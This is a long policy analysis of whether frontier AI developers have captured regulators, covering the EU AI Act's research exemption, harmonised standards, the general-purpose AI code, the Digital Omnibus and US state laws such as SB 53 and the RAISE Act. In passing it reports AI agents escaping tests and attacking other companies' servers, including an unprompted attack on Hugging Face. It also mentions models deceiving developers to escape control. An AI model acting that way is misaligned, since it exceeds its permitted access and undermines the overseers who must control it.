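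Anthropic has also said that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. A company might say this to warn its investors, to discourage the agency, or because it is true. California accuses OpenAI of responding less cooperatively. If a court agrees, that would be evidence of obstruction but not, by itself, of agency capture, because an agency that sues a company has not adopted the company's view.

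Two states, a federal agency and the EU all acted within about five months in 2026, which counts against the idea that developers have already captured their enforcers. These enforcers could still settle cheaply or lose interest, so the outcomes will be better evidence than the announcements.

### The research exemption

A dispute over the EU investigations shows how a decision made while drafting a law can determine how the law is enforced. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover the tests in which the agents escaped because of an exemption for research, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

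The Act contains two exemptions of this kind. The first covers models and systems developed and put into use solely for scientific research, so it would be hard for a commercial developer to rely on it. The second covers research, testing and development of models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A developer can argue that a security test on an unreleased model fits this description exactly, but the argument would be weaker for a model that customers could already use.

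The Commission would have at least two replies. One is that the second exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks another company's servers is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and a developer could answer that it never intended the agent to leave the simulation. On that reading, the Act would cover a planned trial on real websites but not an accidental attack on them, which seems strange.

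The other reply is stronger. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. This duty would mean much less if everything before release were exempt. A developer could respond that the duty begins only once it sells a model in the EU, and that it must then look back at how it built the model. The EU's Court of Justice may have to decide between these readings.

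The legislative history does not suggest that frontier developers were responsible for the exemption. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no general exclusion for research. The Council of national governments added one in its position of December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted its own version, which exempted testing before release but kept real-world testing within the law. The final text combines the Council's and the Parliament's versions.

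According to the Act's preamble, the exclusion is meant to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research. Universities and companies with laboratories had an obvious interest in such a clause. Google was already lobbying in Brussels at the time, and a trade association or company may well have asked for the exclusion. But the Council and the Parliament formally put it into the law, and they had respectable reasons unrelated to escaped agents.

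To establish capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, an accuser would need to show that developers sought the exemption and helped get it adopted, and that it moved the law away from the public interest. It is not enough that a developer benefits from the exemption today. Whether the exemption goes against the public interest is arguable even now, because researchers need to test dangerous abilities before a model goes on sale.

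Developers can still influence how the exemption applies. They can ask the Commission for guidance that reads it broadly, argue for that reading during an investigation, or ask legislators to amend it. All three would have the same aim, but seeking an amendment would count as shaping a rule, while arguing during an investigation would count as influencing its enforcement. A researcher who counted only bills or only investigations would miss part of the campaign.

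### How the stage affects the choice of term

Most of AI developers' visible lobbying is aimed at rules that are still being written. Administrative corruption is therefore a poor description of it, because that term concerns existing rules. Agency capture is also a poor description of what developers did in 2024 and 2025, when few agencies had AI rules to apply.

Knowing whether developers lobby over the making of rules or their enforcement does not help anyone choose between state capture and regulatory capture. A company engaged in either, or in ordinary lobbying, would list mostly bills in its lobbying filings, so such a list does not distinguish among the three. Critics who prefer "state capture" because developers are writing the rules rather than bending them have ruled out only administrative corruption, not regulatory capture.

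Lobbying may soon shift toward enforcement. Developers now face investigations in both the United States and Europe, and some will have more to gain from one favourable decision by the FTC or the Commission than from another amendment. The American lobbying filings for the last quarter of 2026, due in January 2027, will cover the first full quarter since the FTC's investigation began. If companies ask members of Congress or the White House to restrain the agency, those contacts should appear in the filings in some form, but meetings with the FTC itself about the case will not.

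## Who writes the codes and technical standards?

In Europe, companies can help write the detail of AI rules without lobbying any official. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, and companies send staff to the private standards bodies that work out what those requirements mean in practice. For general-purpose models, independent experts wrote a code of practice after long consultations with developers and others. State capture and regulatory capture both describe a firm that influences the state's decisions, so the terms are hardest to apply where the state has asked someone else to do the drafting.

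### How a private standard gains legal force

The standards apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that sorts job applications. The Act requires providers to reduce the risks of these systems to an "acceptable" level, but does not define how much bias or error that allows. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to fill such gaps. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the standards.

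Experts in the committee's working groups draft a text by consensus. A public enquiry follows, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that people can comment even if they do not belong to their national standards body. The national bodies then vote. If the standard passes, the Commission checks it against the Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

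Once the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A company may ignore the standard, but must then prove compliance another way. The EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law since 2016. The European Parliament or a national government can still object to a published standard, and the Commission can withdraw its reference.

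Standards bodies have long written technical standards for toys and medical devices. For AI, they also have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights, as the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* points out.

### Seats, votes and costs

A company joins JTC 21 through a national standards body, which charges a membership fee. A multinational can join the national bodies of several countries where it has offices. In the working groups, a company's employees speak for themselves and their company. Only the national delegations vote on draft standards, after agreeing a position at home.

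EU law also gives four organisations, representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, a right to take part, but they cannot vote. In a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said their average annual EU grants ranged from €366,000 for the trade union organisation to €1.65 million for the one representing small firms. These grants cover all their work on standards, not only AI. Seven Commission officials attend JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law but do not vote or draft.

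CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added a few from other websites. It found 143 people:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

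Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee, Amazon had two and Google at least one. The investigation names no committee members from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so it is mainly evidence about large, established technology companies.

The count is incomplete, since the Commission told the campaigners that more than 200 experts take part. Consultants probably have more reason than civil servants to advertise this work on LinkedIn, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some groups were more likely than others to do so.

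The Commission has given two accounts of the balance. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. A year later it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The questionnaire and the LinkedIn count could both be right, but if the committee had 200 members, at least 36 of the 57 whom the campaigners missed would have to come from outside companies and consultancies. The Commission does not give the questionnaire's response rate or say whether a self-employed consultant counts as independent.

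The number of people listed on a committee may matter less than who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people follow its activities and at most five write the standards. Another expert heard delegates from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realised that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. This gives the company more chances to shape those countries' positions, but not three votes, because a delegation head must present the position that the national committee has agreed.

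Companies can also supply the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said a working group often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so "those who already have a policy can set the frame". Similarly, California's lawmakers turned the developers' voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty.

### The dispute over ISO 42001

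According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, large American technology companies pushed hard for the European committee, JTC 21, to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to cover the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. A Microsoft employee edited both the international standard and the European committee's work on the subject.

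ISO 42001 treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said the international definition of risk would have let a company balance human rights against profit. JTC 21 went through the text line by line to decide what it could keep, and the Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable for the Act.

The committee's own standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the AI Act, and Digital Policy Alert records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The European consumer body ANEC helped draft it from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

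The companies therefore lost the main argument, although outsiders cannot tell how much of their wording survived. They lost partly because the Commission had its own expertise. About a dozen of its officials reviewed every draft standard in February 2025, and it decided not to rely on outside consultants for the final assessment. A regulator without such staff might have accepted the international text.

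### General-purpose models in the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI and had no special rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Parliament voted to require developers of all foundation models (the large models on which other companies build products) to identify and reduce risks. Large technology companies wanted these duties to fall instead on the businesses that use the models.

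Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), which drew on internal documents and lobbying data, concluded that technology companies had disproportionate access to officials and had "largely succeeded" in keeping requirements off foundation models. France, Germany and Italy had proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules, and France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Social Europe reported that opposition from member states severely disrupted the final negotiations.

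The campaigners gave their verdict too early, before negotiators agreed in December 2023 on binding documentation duties for nearly all general-purpose models and risk duties for the most capable ones. The deal was weaker than the Parliament's text but stricter than the Commission's proposal. Carpenter and Moss's test requires an accuser to have a baseline, and whether the law appears to have moved towards industry or away from it depends on which of these texts the accuser chooses. Neither text shows what the law would have been without lobbying, because the Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT was released and the Parliament's text was a negotiating position.

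### Access to the code's drafters

The negotiators left the details of the new duties to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. They produced three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board of national representatives then approved it.

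The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The European Commission calls it a voluntary tool in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* advises companies that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act.

Companies had better access than other organisations to the people who drafted the code, though they did not draft it themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with LobbyControl based on interviews and leaked lobbying papers, reports that model developers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. About 350 other organisations took part mainly in large online meetings. They had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted answered,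 and they could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". They were outweighed in number of organisations, but not in time with the drafters. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain was more generous, saying the process could be seen as a compromise. The AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society, but the office did so while giving developers direct access.

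The investigation relies heavily on anonymous participants, some of whom had lost the argument over the code, and the Commission did not answer the campaigners' questions before publication. But named participants described the meeting rules, and the Commission could easily have corrected their account if it was wrong. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati also accused the Commission, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, of giving a few leading American companies privileged access late in the process.

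### One risk, from draft to draft

This access may have affected how the drafts treated discrimination. The second draft included "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess and reduce. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for it to become optional. The third draft moved it to a list of risks "for potential consideration". A developer would have to examine it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

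The final code names four risks that signatories must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It still lists discrimination as something to consider when looking for other risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

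This is better evidence than most accusations of capture have, because it includes an earlier text, a written request and a change in the direction requested. It does not prove that the request caused the change. The drafters may have found the companies' legal argument correct, since the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a simple hiring tool can discriminate too. But the same definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, which supports the original wording.

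The copyright chapter moved in the same direction. Earlier drafts had required "copyright due diligence" on datasets from other companies, but the third draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Google and Microsoft had objected that the measures would reverse the burden of proof in copyright law.

A representative of a non-profit said the industry had resisted external evaluation, though much less than the copyright measures. Under the final code, signatories must nevertheless have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. SB 53 requires no independent audits, so the EU code is stricter on this point, even though developers had attended workshops with its drafters.

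Developers had another source of power, because a voluntary code is of little use if nobody signs it. One civil society participant thought officials wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign". *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government added to the pressure with a letter to the Commission opposing the code. Lawmakers who had helped write the AI Act feared that the Commission would weaken the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration, according to Fortune (2025). If the US government's letter swayed the Commission, anyone alleging capture would also have to show that the companies were behind the letter.

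### Late standards and the digital omnibus

The dispute over ISO 42001 delayed work on the quality management standard by more than a year. Other standards were also late, and the EU eventually postponed the duties they were meant to explain. In its preamble, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives late standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons that compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

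This regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of a larger package. Negotiators were still discussing the rest of the package, including changes to data protection law, when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

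IAPP reported that technology businesses asked for a delay in mid-2025 and that the Commission refused at the time. In *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, LobbyControl compared the Commission's later proposals with the companies' lobbying positions and presented the similarities as evidence of influence. According to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta met far-right members of the European Parliament 38 times in the current term, compared with once in the previous term, and the omnibus was a priority in those meetings.

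A match between a company's request and a proposal is weak evidence of capture when there is another good reason for both. A small hospital supplier would also want more time if the standards it had to follow did not exist. The delay also did not give frontier developers everything they might have wanted. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and the omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to more of the systems that developers build on their own models. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only bought time.

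The delay would look much worse if companies had deliberately stalled the standards to postpone the law. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large companies of causing delays on purpose to keep the work in international bodies, but they offered no documents to support this. The omnibus also increases the EU's reliance on these committees, because its preamble tells the Commission to request further standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and other safety laws.

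### Voluntary standards in the United States

The United States has no counterpart to the presumption of conformity for frontier models. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that Congress had told it to develop. NIST staff wrote the text, held workshops and invited public comments on drafts. Companies could argue for changes, but NIST decided the final wording.

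Companies have since become more closely involved. NIST set up a US AI Safety Institute and, in 2024, a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups to help develop guidelines and tests. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The body that helps to write guidance for developers therefore also has to defend their interests abroad. Capture is harder to allege here than if staff had gradually adopted the industry's view unnoticed, because the elected administration chose this policy openly.

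NIST cannot fine a company for ignoring its guidance, but laws can give the guidance legal weight. A 2025 Texas AI law gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI. California's and New York's laws refer to national standards, which also gives NIST's guidance some weight. If NIST changes the wording of its guidance, the change may therefore affect a lawsuit in Texas, even though no Texas legislator voted on it.

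### Is anything captured?

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to private standards bodies, so AI companies did not create this arrangement. A company that accepts a seat in such a body is not taking anything from the state.

The stronger complaint is about the decision to use this system for fundamental rights, which the AI Act did for the first time. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation accepts that standards are useful for technical details but objects to using them for decisions about rights. Shrishak thinks the companies' most important success came earlier, when they convinced legislators that AI's social effects were a technical problem. If so, the capture was statutory and happened before JTC 21 began work on the Act. But the Commission had already been using this system for forty years, and Shrishak's judgement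 is not evidence that companies were responsible for its choice.

An advocate of the term "state capture" could argue that firms that write rules with legal force already have what the captors of the 1990s had to buy. The narrow definition of the term still does not fit, because companies pay membership fees to private bodies and nobody has shown that they paid officials. The broad definition of 2017 fits better, since a large company can use its staff, money and expertise to steer a text towards its interests. But the Commission kept the right to reject a standard, and its refusal of ISO 42001 shows that this right has practical effect.

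Regulatory capture raises a different problem. Carpenter and Moss require a shift away from the public interest, but a committee full of industry experts may have favoured industry from the start. Critics can avoid this problem by judging standards against the AI Act, a benchmark they did not choose themselves. A standard that let companies trade people's rights against profit would fall short of the Act, whoever sat on the committee. If the Commission had accepted the definition of risk in ISO 42001, a charge of regulatory capture would have been fairly strong. The code's treatment of discrimination is the best remaining candidate, but the Act is ambiguous on that point.

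CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, who see a hybrid system in which companies help implement the rules that govern them. They are right that this creates a risk of regulatory capture. Whether capture has occurred depends on the final text of the standards, and JTC 21 still had 35 in development when Luxembourg's Portail Qualité listed them.

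The Commission defends the system as ordinary participation. Companies are the main users of the standards and employ many of the people who understand the technology. Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, but the Commission argues that applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude every AI provider. That is a good reason to let companies take part, but not to hide participants' employers. The committee could accept a draft from a Google engineer and still disclose who employs the engineer, and it could require consultants to name their clients.

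On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the inquiry it had opened after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The decision also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. This supports the Commission's defence of its own conduct, but the Ombudsman has no power over the private bodies that decide whether to publish a list of members.

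## Do the developers reliably get the laws they want?

Large technology companies won some arguments over Europe's standards and codes and lost others, and their record in the United States is just as mixed. This matters if a firm has captured the state only when it can be sure of the result. The World Bank's researchers don't require that certainty, but a company that nearly always got its way would have far more power over the law than one that lost half the time.

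### How to score a case

Scoring a case takes three facts: what a company asked for, what its opponents asked for and what the government enacted. If all three fall on one scale, the score can be the share of the disputed distance that the company won. Let *p* be the opponents' demand, *f* the firm's request and *e* the enacted rule. Then

*s* = (*p* − *e*) / (*p* − *f*),

so that 1 means the company got everything it asked for and 0 means it got nothing.

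Industry groups wanted New York to copy California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, set a maximum penalty of $30 million for repeat violations, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed cutting it to California's $1 million. The final law set $3 million, so the industry got $27 million of the $29 million reduction, a score of 93%. Hochul also proposed extending the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to California's 15 days. The final law kept 72 hours, a score of zero.

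Averaging the two scores would be meaningless, because nobody knows how many dollars of penalties a longer deadline is worth. The score also depends on whose request it measures. The trade group NetChoice asked for a veto, so it lost outright even though the penalties fell by 90%.

A high score does not prove influence. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, note that many studies have found decisions that match an industry's wishes, but that few could rule out other explanations. For example, the public and the industry may have the same interests, or officials may be representing their constituents. A company may also ask only for what it expects to get. A company with a low score may still have influence, since it may have failed to stop a bill but prevented a stricter one.

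### How often lobbying succeeds

Some lobbyists win in any system, so the developers' record needs a benchmark. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, examined 98 issues in Washington. According to a review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010), they selected lobbyists by employer and asked each one to name the issue they had most recently raised with Congress. The sample therefore included obscure issues as well as those the media covered.

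About 60% of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, according to a synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*. Most disputes had two sides, and the side with more lobbyists, larger budgets and more campaign donations won only half the time, the magazine Endeavors reported.

One reason is that the American system strongly favours the status quo. A bill has to get through committees, two chambers and past a president, and its opponents need to stop it at only one of those stages. Another reason, which the Progressive Policy Institute raises in discussing the study, is that wealthy groups often oppose each other. Money may therefore help each side considerably without predicting which one wins.

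Baumgartner does not conclude that money is irrelevant. The study found that lobbyists mostly represent elite interests, so many concerns of ordinary people may never become lobbying issues. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used a different method and got a less reassuring result. They compared policy outcomes on more than 2,000 opinion poll questions with the positions of 30 leading interest groups and 10 industries that lobbied heavily. These positions predicted policy substantially better than public opinion did, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014). Both findings can be true if a few leading groups have an advantage that does not show up when budgets are compared in individual disputes.

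Baumgartner's results suggest that if AI developers are ordinary lobbyists, they should find it easier to block a law than to obtain one, and outspending their opponents should not guarantee success. Regularly obtaining new laws over organised opposition would point to unusual power. But the study covered only 1999 to 2002, and policy changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two. The main fights over frontier AI began in 2024, so some of the developers' defeats may not last.

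### The record since 2024

| Episode | Developers' positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended bill; Elon Musk of xAI supported it | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | OpenAI, Google and Meta favoured preemption; Anthropic opposed the moratorium | The Senate removed it |
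| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI and Meta did not | Newsom signed a weakened bill |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025–26 | A trade group that includes Meta opposed it; OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support when Hochul signed it | Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers weaken it |
| Executive order against state AI laws, December 2025 | The split over preemption continued | Federal agencies may challenge state laws, which remain in force |
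| Federal preemption drafts, 2026 | Developers want a national standard but disagree about its content | Congress has passed none of them |

The veto of SB 1047 was the opponents' clearest win. OpenAI argued that Congress, not California, should regulate the most capable models. Anthropic asked lawmakers to narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After they adopted several of its changes, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in dangerous settings. The veto preserved the status quo for exactly one year, until he signed SB 53.

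The moratorium was a much bigger prize, and its defeat shows that developers can't be sure of getting the laws they want. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Two months earlier, OpenAI and Google had asked the White House for federal preemption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium, as did 40 state attorneys general from both parties. Senators tried to save it by shortening it and tying it to federal broadband money, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

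In California, the developers' opposition to SB 53 led to a compromise. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, and it spent $200,000 on lobbying over it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European arrangements. It got a small part of this, since the law lets California accept a federal incident report in place of a state one. Meta put $65 million into two super PACs that mostly support technology-friendly candidates in California. Lawmakers removed independent audits and cut the penalties, but still passed the country's first safety law for frontier models.

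Supporters of preemption tried that autumn to put a moratorium into the annual defence bill and failed again, as Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported. President Trump's executive order of 11 December then gave them part of what they wanted by threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of some federal funding. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

Congress has since tried to combine preemption with regulation. The 269-page House draft of June 2026 would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), even though one of the draft's two sponsors is a Democrat. A safety group quoted by Roll Call thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic has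 also circulated its own bill, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed neither that nor the House and Senate drafts.

This record fits Baumgartner's findings well. Until 2025 there were no frontier AI laws, so the bias toward the status quo helped companies that wanted to block them. Now that California has a law, the same bias hurts companies that want Congress to override it. They have tried to do this through a budget bill, a defence bill and at least two broader drafts, without success.

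The developers also disagree with one another, which makes it hard to say what they want as a group. Anthropic got its way more often than the others, since the moratorium failed and SB 53 passed, but neither outcome is strong evidence of its influence. The moratorium lost by too wide a margin for Anthropic's opposition to have mattered, with 99 senators voting against it. The company endorsed SB 53 only three weeks before Newsom signed it, after much of the bargaining was over. The companies differ less over the content of a state law than over whether states should have one. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for New York's law when Hochul signed it.

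### The New York primary

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly, ran for a Manhattan seat in Congress in 2026. His main obstacle was the Democratic primary on 23 June. Leading the Future, the super PAC that favours lighter regulation, started attacking him in advertisements in December 2025, while Hochul was still deciding what to do with his bill.

Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, added up the spending shortly before the vote:

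| Side | Spending | Main funders named |
|---|---|---|
| Against Bores | $7.6 million, through a subsidiary of Leading the Future | OpenAI president Greg Brockman, investor Marc Andreessen, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale |
| For Bores | More than $10 million, through several groups | Anthropic, in part |
| For Bores | A further $3.5 million pledged | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic |

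Bores lost the nomination to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, as CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) reported.

The side that spent more on AI safety therefore lost, which again fits Baumgartner's findings. The evidence that Leading the Future's spending decided the race is weak. The crowded field included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy. Lasher had once worked for Jerrold Nadler, the congressman whose seat was open, and voters had many reasons to choose Lasher that had nothing to do with AI. Nobody can say how many votes the advertisements changed without polling that compared similar voters who had and had not seen them.

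The campaign may matter more for its effect on other politicians. Bores warned that the spending would deter them from regulating AI, and his co-sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, said the opposition to Bores was "focused solely and wholly" on the bill. A legislator elsewhere who is considering a similar bill now knows that it could attract more than $7 million in hostile advertising, but also that another part of the industry may spend even more in support. It should become clearer which of these influences legislators more in 2027, when most state legislatures start new sessions.

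### Do the RAISE Act amendments count as capture?

The changes to Bores's bill are the best American case for applying Carpenter and Moss's three-step test, because the texts before and after the bargaining are public. Both houses passed the bill in June 2025, and Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. A New York governor can offer to sign a bill if lawmakers agree to pass "chapter amendments" to it in the next session. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Hochul threatened a veto unless lawmakers replaced the whole text with that of California's law. They bargained with her for about ten days, and she signed the amended version in March 2026.

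Carpenter and Moss require a critic to state a standard for the public interest that evidence could defeat. Suppose the standard here is that the state should learn about a dangerous failure before it kills anyone, and that developers should not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Opponents could defeat this standard by showing that early reports would overwhelm officials with trivial incidents, or that companies would withhold safe and useful models because they could not tell what "unreasonable" meant.

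Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that another measure of capture is whether policy departs from the statutes that elected politicians have enacted. That measure does not work well here, because Hochul signed the June text only because lawmakers had promised to replace it. The June text and the amendments were parts of the same political bargain, so it would be a mistake to treat the first as the public interest and the second as capture.

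The safety standard therefore has to be judged on its merits, and it faces serious objections. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the bill gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide what an unreasonable risk was. Hochul made a similar point in her approval message, writing that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). The bill was nonetheless popular. Of the 79 letters that legislators received, 73 supported it, as did 84% of New Yorkers in one poll, though few of the people polled can have had a view on the definition of a safety incident.

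The table compares the original bill (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), Hochul's opening proposal, which closely followed California's law, and the final text (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

| Provision | Legislature, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Final text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $500 million |
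| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million for any violation | $1 million and $3 million |

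By the safety standard, the two largest losses are the ban on unsafe releases and the early warnings. The amended law still requires a report within 72 hours, but in three of the four situations that trigger one, somebody has already suffered harm. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The San Francisco Public Press calls the result "post-disaster documentation", which is fair except in that fourth situation.

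OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face without a user's request, shows the difference between the two versions of the law. The June 2025 text would have been in force by then, and it covered such behaviour if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack to New York within three days. The amended law starts in January 2027 and counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Even if it had been in force, OpenAI would not have had to report the attack unless the agents had also deceived the company in the way the exception describes.

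The final text also drops a provision that let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to change its conduct. Few accounts of the amendments mention this, but such an order could affect a company with billions in revenue more than a $1 million penalty would.

Some changes made the law stricter. The June text defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, while the final text covers risks to more than 50. Large developers must now disclose their owners and send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Lawmakers also won back several points from Hochul. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that safety plans must describe in detail how a company will "handle" risks, while Hochul's version required only a description of how it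 would "approach" them. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also finds oversight provisions that California's law lacks.

The new revenue threshold exempts well-funded companies with little revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist. The change serves venture capital firms, which invest in such companies. It does not help the largest developers, since both versions cover them, and it leaves Google and OpenAI with duties that some of their future competitors escape.

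On balance, the policy moved away from the safety standard and towards what much of the industry wanted. The second step therefore holds if we compare the final law with the bill that the legislature passed. But several industry groups had requested a veto, and compared with that, the final law is a clear defeat for them.

The industry's intent to influence New York's AI bill is easy to show. A representative of the industry association Tech:NYC told *The New York Times* that the group wanted the bill to resemble California's law more closely. AI companies were making the same request, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), and Hochul then proposed California's wording almost verbatim. After she signed the bill, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as "a positive step".

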